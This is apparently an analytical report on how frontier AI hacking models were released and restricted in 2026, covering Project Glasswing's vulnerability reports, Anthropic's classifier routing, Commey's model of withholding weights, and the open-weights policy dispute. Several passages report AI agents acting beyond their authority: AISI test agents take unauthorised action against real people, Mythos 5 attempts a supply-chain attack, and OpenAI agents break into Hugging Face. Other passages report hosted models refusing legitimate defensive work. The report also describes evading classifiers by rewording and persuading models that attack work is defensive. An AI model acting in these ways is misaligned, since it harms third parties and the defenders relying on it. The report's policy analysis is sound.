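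In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of repairs. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had repaired flaws without announcing it. Others were overwhelmed, and a few had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average.

The first reason was much weaker by the time of Garrity's count, because the 90 days had run out for nearly all the flaws reported by May. Even if all 421 repairs, and all 247 reports that Anthropic had since withdrawn or marked as duplicates, concerned the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, more than half of those flaws would still have been open, unless maintainers had quietly repaired many of them.

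Garrity also found that, of the flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. He doubts Anthropic's claim that about nine in ten of its reports are genuine, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate reports than repaired flaws. But withdrawn and duplicate reports made up only 9 per cent of the ledger, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim. The claim remains uncertain because maintainers had received 2,096 reports of flaws they had not yet repaired, and they may still reject some of them. Of the five flaws Mythos reported in the file-transfer program curl, only one was a real vulnerability.

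Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws, five times as many as the maintainers had repaired in five months of reports from a stronger model. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who owns the code, since a company can assign paid staff to the job, while volunteers get reports from strangers on top of their usual work.

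Most of the money went to finding flaws, which was already the easy part of the job. Of the $104 million Anthropic committed, $100 million was for running the model. The other $4 million was for donations, and would have come to about $14,000 for each of the 281 projects Anthropic had sent reports to by May. Anthropic recognised the problem and said in June that it would gradually shift its support to getting repairs written and installed.

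A list of thousands of unrepaired flaws is another secret to guard. At 10 kilobytes per flaw, a figure made up for illustration, a list of 26,000 would take up 260 megabytes and be far easier to steal than the weights. While the reports were pending, other people found some of the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic told them.

### One model under two names

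On 9 June Anthropic released the next version under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for the public, and Claude Mythos 5 is for a small group of vetted defenders and infrastructure providers. The two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are filters that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about certain topics in hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains. Anthropic lifts some of these restrictions in Mythos.

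Sending a flagged request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, is less disruptive for users than refusing it. A student who asks an innocent question about viruses still gets an answer, so Anthropic can set the classifiers to catch doubtful cases. A criminal also gets an answer from Opus 4.8, but Anthropic judged that model too weak to carry out the most dangerous requests.

Classifiers also miss some dangerous requests. If they missed one in a hundred, to use an invented figure, an attacker who tried 100 different wordings would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one full answer. But a long attack needs many answers in a row, and someone who keeps triggering the classifiers gives Anthropic a reason to close the account.

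Outsiders can't easily judge the timing. On 22 May, and again on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. A week later its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable because it had become more confident in its safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). The safeguards may well have been in the last stage of testing on 2 June, but the public had only Anthropic's word that they had become good enough.

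By December the current versions were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets out who can apply for access to Mythos. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three access levels since October, and biologists apply through a similar programme for the life sciences. The original Glasswing partners moved to a level called Specialized Access. The price had fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

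Ordinary users lose little by having Fable instead of Mythos. On a test of scientific work at a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. Vaccine researchers and security testers lose much more, so Anthropic has to check who they are.

Anthropic now also requires verification to use the advanced hacking abilities of its cheaper models, Opus and Sonnet, because a company that restricted only its flagship would soon be selling the same ability in its other models. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.3 per cent on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 had scored 78.3 per cent.

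### What Anthropic can take back

Anthropic hosts these models, so it can still withdraw them. It did so within weeks of the June release, when the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

The government overruled the company, which partly answers the complaint that a private company decides whom to trust. But the government's decision also had drawbacks. Defenders lost a tool in the middle of their work, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, although much of the software the world depends on comes from elsewhere.

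Anthropic could cut off a partner that turned hostile, but the partner would keep every flaw it had found and every exploit the model had written for it. The company therefore tries to catch misuse early by storing Mythos users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and checking them. It is also developing a system that runs the checks on records kept by the customer. Until that is ready, some verified customers may keep existing agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing, which leaves the company less able to monitor some of the users with the fewest restrictions.

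Vetting users doesn't guard against harmful actions the model takes on its own. AISI is about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find, yet it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine hacking tests. In October AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on.

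The weights remain a target during both stages of release. Limiting who can use the model can keep out criminals who would buy access to misuse it, but it doesn't stop a state that is able to steal the weights. Because Fable and Mythos are one model, a thief who copied the weights behind the public service would have Mythos with fewer restrictions than any vetted customer.

### Howard's proposal for the best model

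Jeremy Howard, whose 2023 essay argued that restricting powerful models would only concentrate power, responded the day after Fable's release with a proposal that Willison quotes. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it to develop frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and that no company could use its lead to pull further ahead.

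Howard accused Anthropic of doing the reverse, by using its best model for its own frontier research while saying it would sabotage others who tried the same. He would rather open AI research to as many people as possible than slow it, but he argues that a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should start by restraining itself.

Progress at the frontier would not necessarily stop. Suppose a second laboratory uses the leader's model to build a better one. The second laboratory is now barred from using its new model for research, but the first can use it to retake the lead. They could continue this way indefinitely, each using the other's best model. A leader could also keep improving its systems with its second-best model, or leave its strongest model unannounced so that it isn't ranked.

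Howard's rule would do more to limit the concentration of power. A model that speeds up AI research helps its owner most if nobody else has it, and under the rule everyone else would. The leading company might reply that this hands the lead to someone less careful, which was Bostrom's worry about openness. That reply is weaker from a company that already sells the model to its competitors for other work.

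Howard doesn't specify in his short post whether "access" means the weights or a hosted service. Releasing the weights would also give access to the criminals whom Project Glasswing was meant to keep out. A hosted service could keep Fable's restrictions on hacking and biology while lifting those on AI research, which would address most of his complaint without helping attackers. But this would also make distillation easier, so the developer would lose its lead sooner.

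### OpenAI's trusted access

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security experts soon after Project Glasswing started. This was a specialised, modified version of an existing model, so OpenAI began by restricting an addition to its range, while Anthropic was holding back its most capable general model.

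The difference shrank as OpenAI's general models improved. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, OpenAI first showed GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, because the US government had asked for time to assess it, and released it to the public on 9 July. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first model to reach that level of its safety policy. The rating means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). OpenAI delayed public access, then released the model with its most advanced hacking abilities held back.

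Both companies therefore sell the public a version of their model with safeguards and give its full hacking abilities only to people they have checked. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) complains that "Everybody now has a model you're not allowed to use." A defender whom one company rejects can apply to the other, but both are likely to reject many of the same people, such as hobbyists and researchers without an employer to vouch for them.

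### How long the lead lasted

Mythos Preview was unmatched for about three weeks. According to the Korean news site Digital Today, AISI reported on 30 April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved 71.4 per cent of its hardest short hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview. AISI concluded that the gains were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

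A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. AISI found that it was also the first model to complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, six successes rather than three on the first attack could easily be luck, but the Cooling Tower result suggests that Anthropic had regained a lead.

Open-weight models took longer to match Mythos Preview. In July, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in the network attack, still fewer than the 22 Mythos Preview had completed in April.

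How much time defenders gained therefore depends on which attackers they were worried about. They had about three weeks before a second company matched the model on AISI's tests, nine weeks before the public could use a version of its successor with safeguards, and more than three months before anyone could download an equally capable model without them. Nine weeks is less than the 90 days that maintainers customarily get to fix a single flaw. If the downloadable model had appeared that soon, the project would have done little for open-source software, though partners who could fix their own code would still have benefited.

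Meanwhile, the most capable models had become much stronger than Mythos Preview. AISI spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models solved it.

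| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has three separately administered sections and much stronger protection than the network in April's test. AISI had not planted a way in. The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research section, with no human help or internet connection.

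Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems from the start. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons and that the software lacked the latest patches. The network was also smaller and tidier than most companies' networks and used no cloud services.

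Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The setup error makes the result hard to interpret on its own, so the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public only in July, is more informative.

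Another tester, Irregular, found a large but less complete improvement between the same two generations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the success rate on hard tasks rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any task in the most difficult group.

Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models at hacking during 2027, assuming the usual lag of a few months. He advised organisations to repair their systems within hours rather than days. In May, the maintainers who received Mythos Preview's most serious reports were taking two weeks on average to write a repair, which users then still had to install.

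## A model of whom withholding delays

The nine weeks between Mythos Preview and its public successor helped defenders only if attackers had nothing as good in the meantime. In 2026 Commey modelled this problem mathematically, starting from the idea that withholding weights delays only people who can't get a substitute. If spies and organised criminals can get one and most defenders can't, a developer that keeps its weights private may delay defenders for longer than the attackers it is worried about.

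### Four policies and three groups

Commey considers a laboratory that has already trained an AI model useful for both attack and defence. It can choose one of four policies:

- controlled access, in which the laboratory keeps the weights and decides who may use the model
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model now and everyone gets the weights later
- safeguarded open weights, published at once with refusals that a skilled user can remove
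- minimally restricted open weights, published at once with few safeguards

Three groups respond to a laboratory's choice to release or withhold its model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and well-funded criminals, look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds it. Opportunistic misusers don't make that effort, and do harm only if a capable model is cheap and easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect software and other systems.

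In Commey's model, adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a random time. Each group has a constant rate, *s* for adversaries and *d* for defenders, so its chance of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*st*) or 1 − e^(−*dt*). The average wait is one divided by the rate. In Commey's main example, *s* is 0.95 a year and *d* is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. After a year, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute. Commey chose these rates to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data.

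### Why closing one route may change little

An adversary can steal the weights, distil the hosted model, train its own, or wait for another developer to publish something similar. It lacks a substitute at time *t* only if none of these routes has succeeded by then. If two routes are independent and succeed at constant rates *a* and *b*, the chance that neither has succeeded by time *t* is e^(−*at*) × e^(−*bt*) = e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*), so the rates add.

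Suppose the adversaries' rate of 0.95 consists of 0.50 from other developers' open weights, 0.20 from distillation, 0.15 from theft and 0.10 from training their own model. This split is invented.

| Route closed completely | Remaining rate | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 13 months | 61% |
| Theft | 0.80 | 15 months | 55% |
| Distillation | 0.75 | 16 months | 53% |
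| Other developers' open weights | 0.45 | 27 months | 36% |

With these figures, perfect security would gain the laboratory a little over two months. If theft accounted for 0.75 of the 0.95 instead, stopping it would raise the average wait to five years. The benefit of guarding weights therefore depends on how much of an adversary's total rate comes from theft, which probably differs a great deal between a state with its own AI industry and a terrorist group without one. The table may also overstate the gain in every row, because an adversary that finds one route closed can put more effort into the others.

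### What restriction and release each change

To compare the groups under restriction, Commey adds up the time for which each has the capability, counting later years for less. The discount rate *r* is 0.35, so a year of access that begins a year from now is worth about 70 per cent of one that begins today. A group that finds a substitute at time *T* has access worth e^(−*rT*)/*r* from then on. Averaged over all the times at which adversaries might find one, this comes to

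*A* = *s* / (*r*(*s* + *r*)),

and the same formula with *d* in place of *s* applies to defenders. *A* always rises with the rate. Restriction therefore gives adversaries an access advantage exactly when *s* is greater than *d*. In the main example they get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90, out of a possible 2.86.

Release closes that gap by giving everyone the model at once, but it also gives adversaries a capability they might not otherwise have had. At date *t*, release adds *q* × e^(−*st*) to a group's expected capability, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−*st*) is the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to every group, then after a year release adds 39 per cent of its full value for adversaries, 50 per cent for defenders and almost 100 per cent for opportunistic misusers, who would otherwise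 almost certainly still have no substitute.

For this reason, the fact that adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders does not by itself justify release. Release may most help a group that restriction was successfully keeping out, and the model may be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so release adds slightly more to adversaries' capability than to defenders'. In another, defenders find substitutes faster, and release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries' capability as to defenders'.

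Commey also works out how fast adversaries have to be before release becomes the better choice. Consider the net loss from releasing if adversaries could never have found a substitute, and divide it by all the harm they would do if they had the model from the start. Call the result θ (theta). In a simplified version of the model where harm rises in proportion to capability, release is better when

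*s* / (*s* + *r*) > θ.

The left side is the share of that harm which adversaries would have done anyway with a substitute. Release is better if their average wait for one is under 23 months when θ is 0.6, or under four months when θ is 0.9. If θ is 1 or more, release isn't better however short the wait, because opportunistic misuse or permanent losses outweigh the benefits even when adversaries already have everything they want. If the benefits are large enough, the model is worth releasing however long the wait.

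Withholding the weights keeps nothing from a state that has already stolen them or trained an equal model, so the only remaining reasons to withhold concern other people. The laboratory has to weigh the opportunistic misuse and permanent losses that withholding prevents against the help it denies to defenders. Even if Howard is right that secrecy will fail against states, that does not settle the comparison.

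### Whether defenders finish in time

During a defender-first window, selected defenders are not safer until they have installed repairs. Commey gives them a deployment rate *m*. They get a real head start only if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes after *t* years. The probability is

*P* = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*)).

The fraction is the defenders' chance of beating the adversaries in a race with no time limit. The other factor is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. With constant rates, who finishes first doesn't depend on when they finish, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

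With *m* = 2.5, *s* = 0.95 and a window of one year, *P* is about 0.70, because defenders need nearly five months on average and adversaries more than twice as long. With *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 4, *P* is only about 0.11 for the same window, because defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. Even an unlimited window would raise *P* only to one in nine. These inputs are illustrative too.

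At the first pair of rates, a nine-week window, as short as Mythos Preview's, would give a 33 per cent chance of success. Doubling the window to 18 weeks would raise this to 51 per cent, and doubling the deployment rate while keeping the window at nine weeks would raise it to 54 per cent. A developer can therefore help defenders about as much by paying for repairs as by delaying release, and repairs don't keep the model from other customers.

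Deploying faster can also cause problems that Commey leaves out. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes some of the failures at American banks and the National Security Agency in November 2026 to a rapid succession of security patches for flaws that AI had found. *P* also describes one typical deployment, so a high value does not mean that a hospital is protected if its software supplier was not among the selected defenders.

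### Which policy comes out best

Commey uses the full version of the model to rank all four policies. In it, harm rises at an increasing rate as the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do widens. Commey then adds opportunistic misuse and a one-time loss from being unable to recall published weights, and sets these against general benefits such as privacy, competition and local control.

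With the main inputs, the defender-first window scores −1.07, safeguarded open weights −1.11, controlled access −1.46 and minimally restricted weights −1.96. The units have no meaning outside the model. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey capped its length at two years and warns against reading the figure as a recommendation.

Since all the inputs are uncertain, Commey also varied 13 of them, running the model on 2,048 combinations of values spread evenly over chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent.

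The percentages measure how much of the chosen ranges each policy does best in, and nobody knows where in those ranges the real world lies. The 43.6 per cent is therefore not the probability that safeguarded open weights are the right policy. The shares changed considerably when Commey repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges.

| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Main ranges | Wide ranges |
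|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Defender-first window or safeguarded open weights | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |

With the wide ranges, safeguarded open weights came first in 33.4 per cent of combinations and controlled access in 32.3 per cent. The share for controlled access was four times as large as with the narrow ranges, although no fact about AI had changed. Many of the wins were also very small. Of the 642 combinations in which the defender-first window came first, 118 were near ties.

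The analysis is more useful for showing which inputs matter. When Commey sorted the combinations by how fast adversaries find substitutes, controlled access came out best in 25.3 per cent of the slowest quarter and 12.9 per cent of the fastest. When Commey sorted them by the amount of opportunistic misuse, the figures were 2.5 per cent for the lowest quarter and 38.2 per cent for the highest. So opportunistic misusers, who have no other route to the model, affect the ranking more than the spies that most arguments about theft focus on.

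The model assumes that most defenders get only a small general benefit from a withheld AI model until they find a substitute. This assumption makes controlled access look worse throughout. It fits Mythos Preview, which about 50 organisations could use at first, but it fits Fable 5 much less well, because any defender could buy access to Fable 5 and use it for most tasks on the day it came out.

### Catastrophe as an input

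In Commey's model, the analyst enters the expected permanent loss, and the model subtracts it from the score for open weights. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. In the main example, the expected permanent loss is 0.38 for safeguarded open weights, which is less than the harm that opportunistic misusers would do in a single year with a minimally restricted AI model.

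Safeguarded open weights beat controlled access by only 0.35 units in that example, so raising the permanent loss from 0.38 to about 0.73 would reverse the order. The main set of 2,048 combinations included no permanent loss above 0.65. If a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as a year of opportunistic misuse, an added one-in-1,800 chance of catastrophe would be enough to put controlled access ahead. Two people can accept every equation and still choose opposite policies if one worries mainly about engineered pandemics and the other mainly about phishing.

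### Constant rates and the missing contest

With a constant rate, an adversary that has been looking for two years is no more likely to find a substitute next month than one that started today. In practice, a substitute tends to arrive on the day another developer releases a comparable model. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking. If a substitute were certain to appear after exactly six months, defenders with a deployment rate of 2.5 would have a 71 per cent chance of finishing first. Commey's formula, with the same six-month average and a one-year window, gives 55 per cent. The formula may therefore undervalue a window when defenders can work quickly and the next release is some way off.

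A new open-weight release also reaches adversaries and defenders at the same time, whereas Commey treats their waiting times as independent. Adversaries would therefore less often have a substitute while defenders had none, which changes the estimate of harm. The result about access advantage stays the same because it depends only on each group's average wait.

Commey's model also leaves out how attackers and defenders respond to each other. In reality, a patch can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this contest week by week. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch.

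The weekly chances of success in Landolt and colleagues' model imply that if both sides had Mythos Preview, an attacker would need about seven weeks on average to get a working exploit and a defender about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker had only Claude Opus 4.6, it would need nearly 12 weeks, and the defender would usually ship first. The researchers found that when both sides got better AI, attacks became more frequent and defenders' losses barely fell, from 13.8 units with GPT-4o to 13.2 with Mythos Preview. Giving defenders the better model first cut their losses to 9.5.

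Landolt and colleagues varied the inputs at random and found early access for defenders to be the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the AI model. For Mythos Preview they put the ideal window at about 168 days (24 weeks). That figure depends heavily on the inputs. With one flaw instead of the assumed two, the window falls to 12 weeks. GPT-5.1 supplied the weekly probabilities by playing five invented experts. Landolt and colleagues also set the cost of delay within the range where a window of limited length is best.

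More importantly, attackers in their model have only the older AI until the window closes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests after about three weeks, so any attacker who could get past its safeguards had a substitute long before day 168. Commey allows for substitutes but leaves out the contest, and nobody has yet combined the two. In these models, a head start is valuable only while attackers are actually behind.

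### Six things nobody has measured

Before anyone could use Commey's model to decide on a real release, they would need to know six things:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long defenders of different kinds take to get one legally, and what it costs them
- how long it takes to turn access to a model into protection that works
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
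- how much extra defence comes from wider participation, and whether attack or protection is cheaper to produce with the same capability
- how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive records on their own machines

The measured lag of open-weight models doesn't give the first item, because an adversary may steal a model before anyone publishes an equal one, or may lack the hardware to run the published one. Project Glasswing's records provide some evidence on the third item, since repairs to its partners' own software and to volunteer projects took such different amounts of time that a single deployment rate would describe neither.

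The fourth may be the hardest to measure, because these attackers don't exist until the release. This is unfortunate, since opportunistic misuse strongly affects the ranking. A developer could learn something from how many accounts it closes for clumsy attempts at crime, but that would miss people who never tried because they expected a refusal.

### Hugging Face's response to an attack

The sixth item became a practical problem in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, the platform that hosts open models. Hugging Face's security team had a log of more than 17,000 actions and wanted AI to help reconstruct what the agents had done.

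Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first sent the material to frontier models through commercial APIs. The records contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the providers. According to ETN's Finnish report *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf later said the company had tried several models.

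The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines and used it to work out the sequence of events, find which login credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack records, and the credentials in them, inside the company.

The case clearly shows that controlled access can fail legitimate defenders when they most need it. It is less clear how much GLM-5.2 improved the response because, as Commey points out, nobody ran the same records through another model, or measured how often the hosted models refused and how long an exception would have taken.

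Some people drew stronger conclusions from the episode than Hugging Face did in its report. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that all defenders need powerful open models, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Delangue's business is built around open models. The company's report says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

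Loosening the safeguards would help some attackers too. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers in other recent breaches had persuaded AI models that the work was defensive. After the intrusion, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which, according to The Record, allows use of its frontier models without the restrictive filters. This exception came after the event and covers one well-known company. Commey suggests arranging such exceptions in advance for critical infrastructure and national response teams, or giving them a vetted model to run privately. The developer would not need to publish that model.

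A similar case followed in October, when hackers attacked the open-source coding platform OpenCode for two days. According to 72news.ru, a Russian site summarising an Axios report, hosted models helped at first but refused once the defenders tried to load suspected malicious code, and OpenCode had to get special access from OpenAI to continue. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) also warns that restrictive models hamper the response to live attacks.

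*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the best count of such refusals, based on 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The AI models refused 12.2 per cent of requests overall, but 34.3 per cent of those to analyse malicious software and 43.8 per cent of those to help secure a system. They refused more often when students said they were authorised (21.8 per cent) than when they didn't (11.6 per cent), perhaps because would-be attackers often make the same claim.

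These rates may be out of date because the three models are from 2024. They also include vague or watered-down answers, which Campbell and colleagues counted as refusals. One of the three, Llama 3.3, is an open-weight model and still refused 6.6 per cent of the time, so downloading a model does not by itself end the refusals.

Hugging Face's experience also fits Commey's model in a way that is less favourable to further releases. The company found a substitute within days, because Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 a month earlier and because few organisations know more about running open models. By Commey's formula, publishing another model of the same strength would help such a defender very little. It would do more for a small company that can't run a large model by itself, but only if somebody helps the company use the weights.

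### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

People in computer security have argued about disclosure for decades, and usually favour publishing a flaw once the software's maker has had time to fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether this practice suits AI research. Some people, including the two Brown University students who replicated GPT-2, had used it to defend publishing such language models.

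Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers and defenders would each get the knowledge anyway, and whether they could use it. They then ask whether an effective defence exists and how hard it is to spread. Software flaws are often easy to defend against, because a programmer can write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. They contrast this with a method, published by a researcher in 2003, for working out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building.

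Shevlane and Dafoe expected much misuse of AI to exploit weaknesses that are hard to fix, as with the locks. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice to get a company to send them money. This works because people recognise one another by voice, and nobody can change that habit with a patch. Detection software may not help if it has to monitor everyone's calls and wrongly flags some of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

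A frontier model may be able to help with both software flaws and pathogens. Commey's rates apply to one capability at a time, so an analyst could well find that releasing the weights is better than withholding them where hacking is concerned, but worse where biology is. But the developer can't release the weights for one capability and withhold them for the other.

Shevlane and Dafoe also anticipated Commey's point about who gains most. They describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are able to use a piece of knowledge but unable to discover it. For the weights of a model like Kimi K3, these are people who can afford to rent the machines that run it but not to train an equivalent, a group that includes most criminal gangs and most companies. Commey's formula leaves out the requirement that people be able to use the weights. It counts opportunistic misusers as gaining the model's full value,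 but those without access to the hardware gain nothing until someone offers the model as a service or produces a smaller version.

Commey disagrees with Shevlane and Dafoe about developers' argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Commey counts other developers' releases as another way to get a substitute, so they reduce the harm attributed to a given release. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave those other releases out of the assessment and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

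Whether other developers also withhold their weights can make a large difference. In the invented split of the adversaries' rate given earlier, other developers' open weights contribute 0.50 of the 0.95. If a laboratory assumes those releases will happen anyway, its own would give adversaries an extra 39 per cent of the model's value after a year. If every developer withheld its weights, the rate would fall to 0.45, and a joint decision to publish would give adversaries an extra 64 per cent. A company deciding alone has to take its rivals' releases as given, but a government writing rules for several developers should use the higher figure for those it can bind.

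## The 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 forced the American government to decide whether to restrict open-weight models, including Chinese ones it had little power over. Companies and writers soon widened the argument to whether anyone should publish frontier weights. Most of the companies stood to gain from the policy they defended, which is a reason to examine their premises closely, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

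### Restrictions that Washington considered

The Trump administration had considered restricting Chinese models well before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. It also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Security officials considered an advisory that would have discouraged companies from using them. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

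Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation stopped all four plans. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

K3 revived these ideas after some of the officials who had opposed them had left. According to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries discussed sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of Chinese open models. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued against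 them. The administration backed off, and people in the industry expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September.

According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration settled in public on supporting open weights and ordinary distillation, but treating large-scale covert distillation as theft, to which it might respond with sanctions. This distinction would let the government punish Moonshot without affecting other open models, provided it could prove what Moonshot had done.

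A blacklist can hurt a company, but it does little about weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published a model's weights, export controls work only at certain chokepoints. The government's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect because Anthropic hosts both models. The order required a licence for any foreign person to have access, and Anthropic, unable to check every user's nationality, switched both models off worldwide. Nobody could have switched off K3 worldwide. Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai, was already on the Entity List when it published the open-weight model that American government testers rated the best at hacking so far.

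### The open letter of 24 July

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and 20 other organisations signed the first version of NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter against restrictions. By 3 August, the copy on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

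The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, for two main reasons. First, attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably strong models. Second, restricting advanced AI to a few closed services makes each one a single point of failure and gives a few companies control of a critical technology. They add that closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

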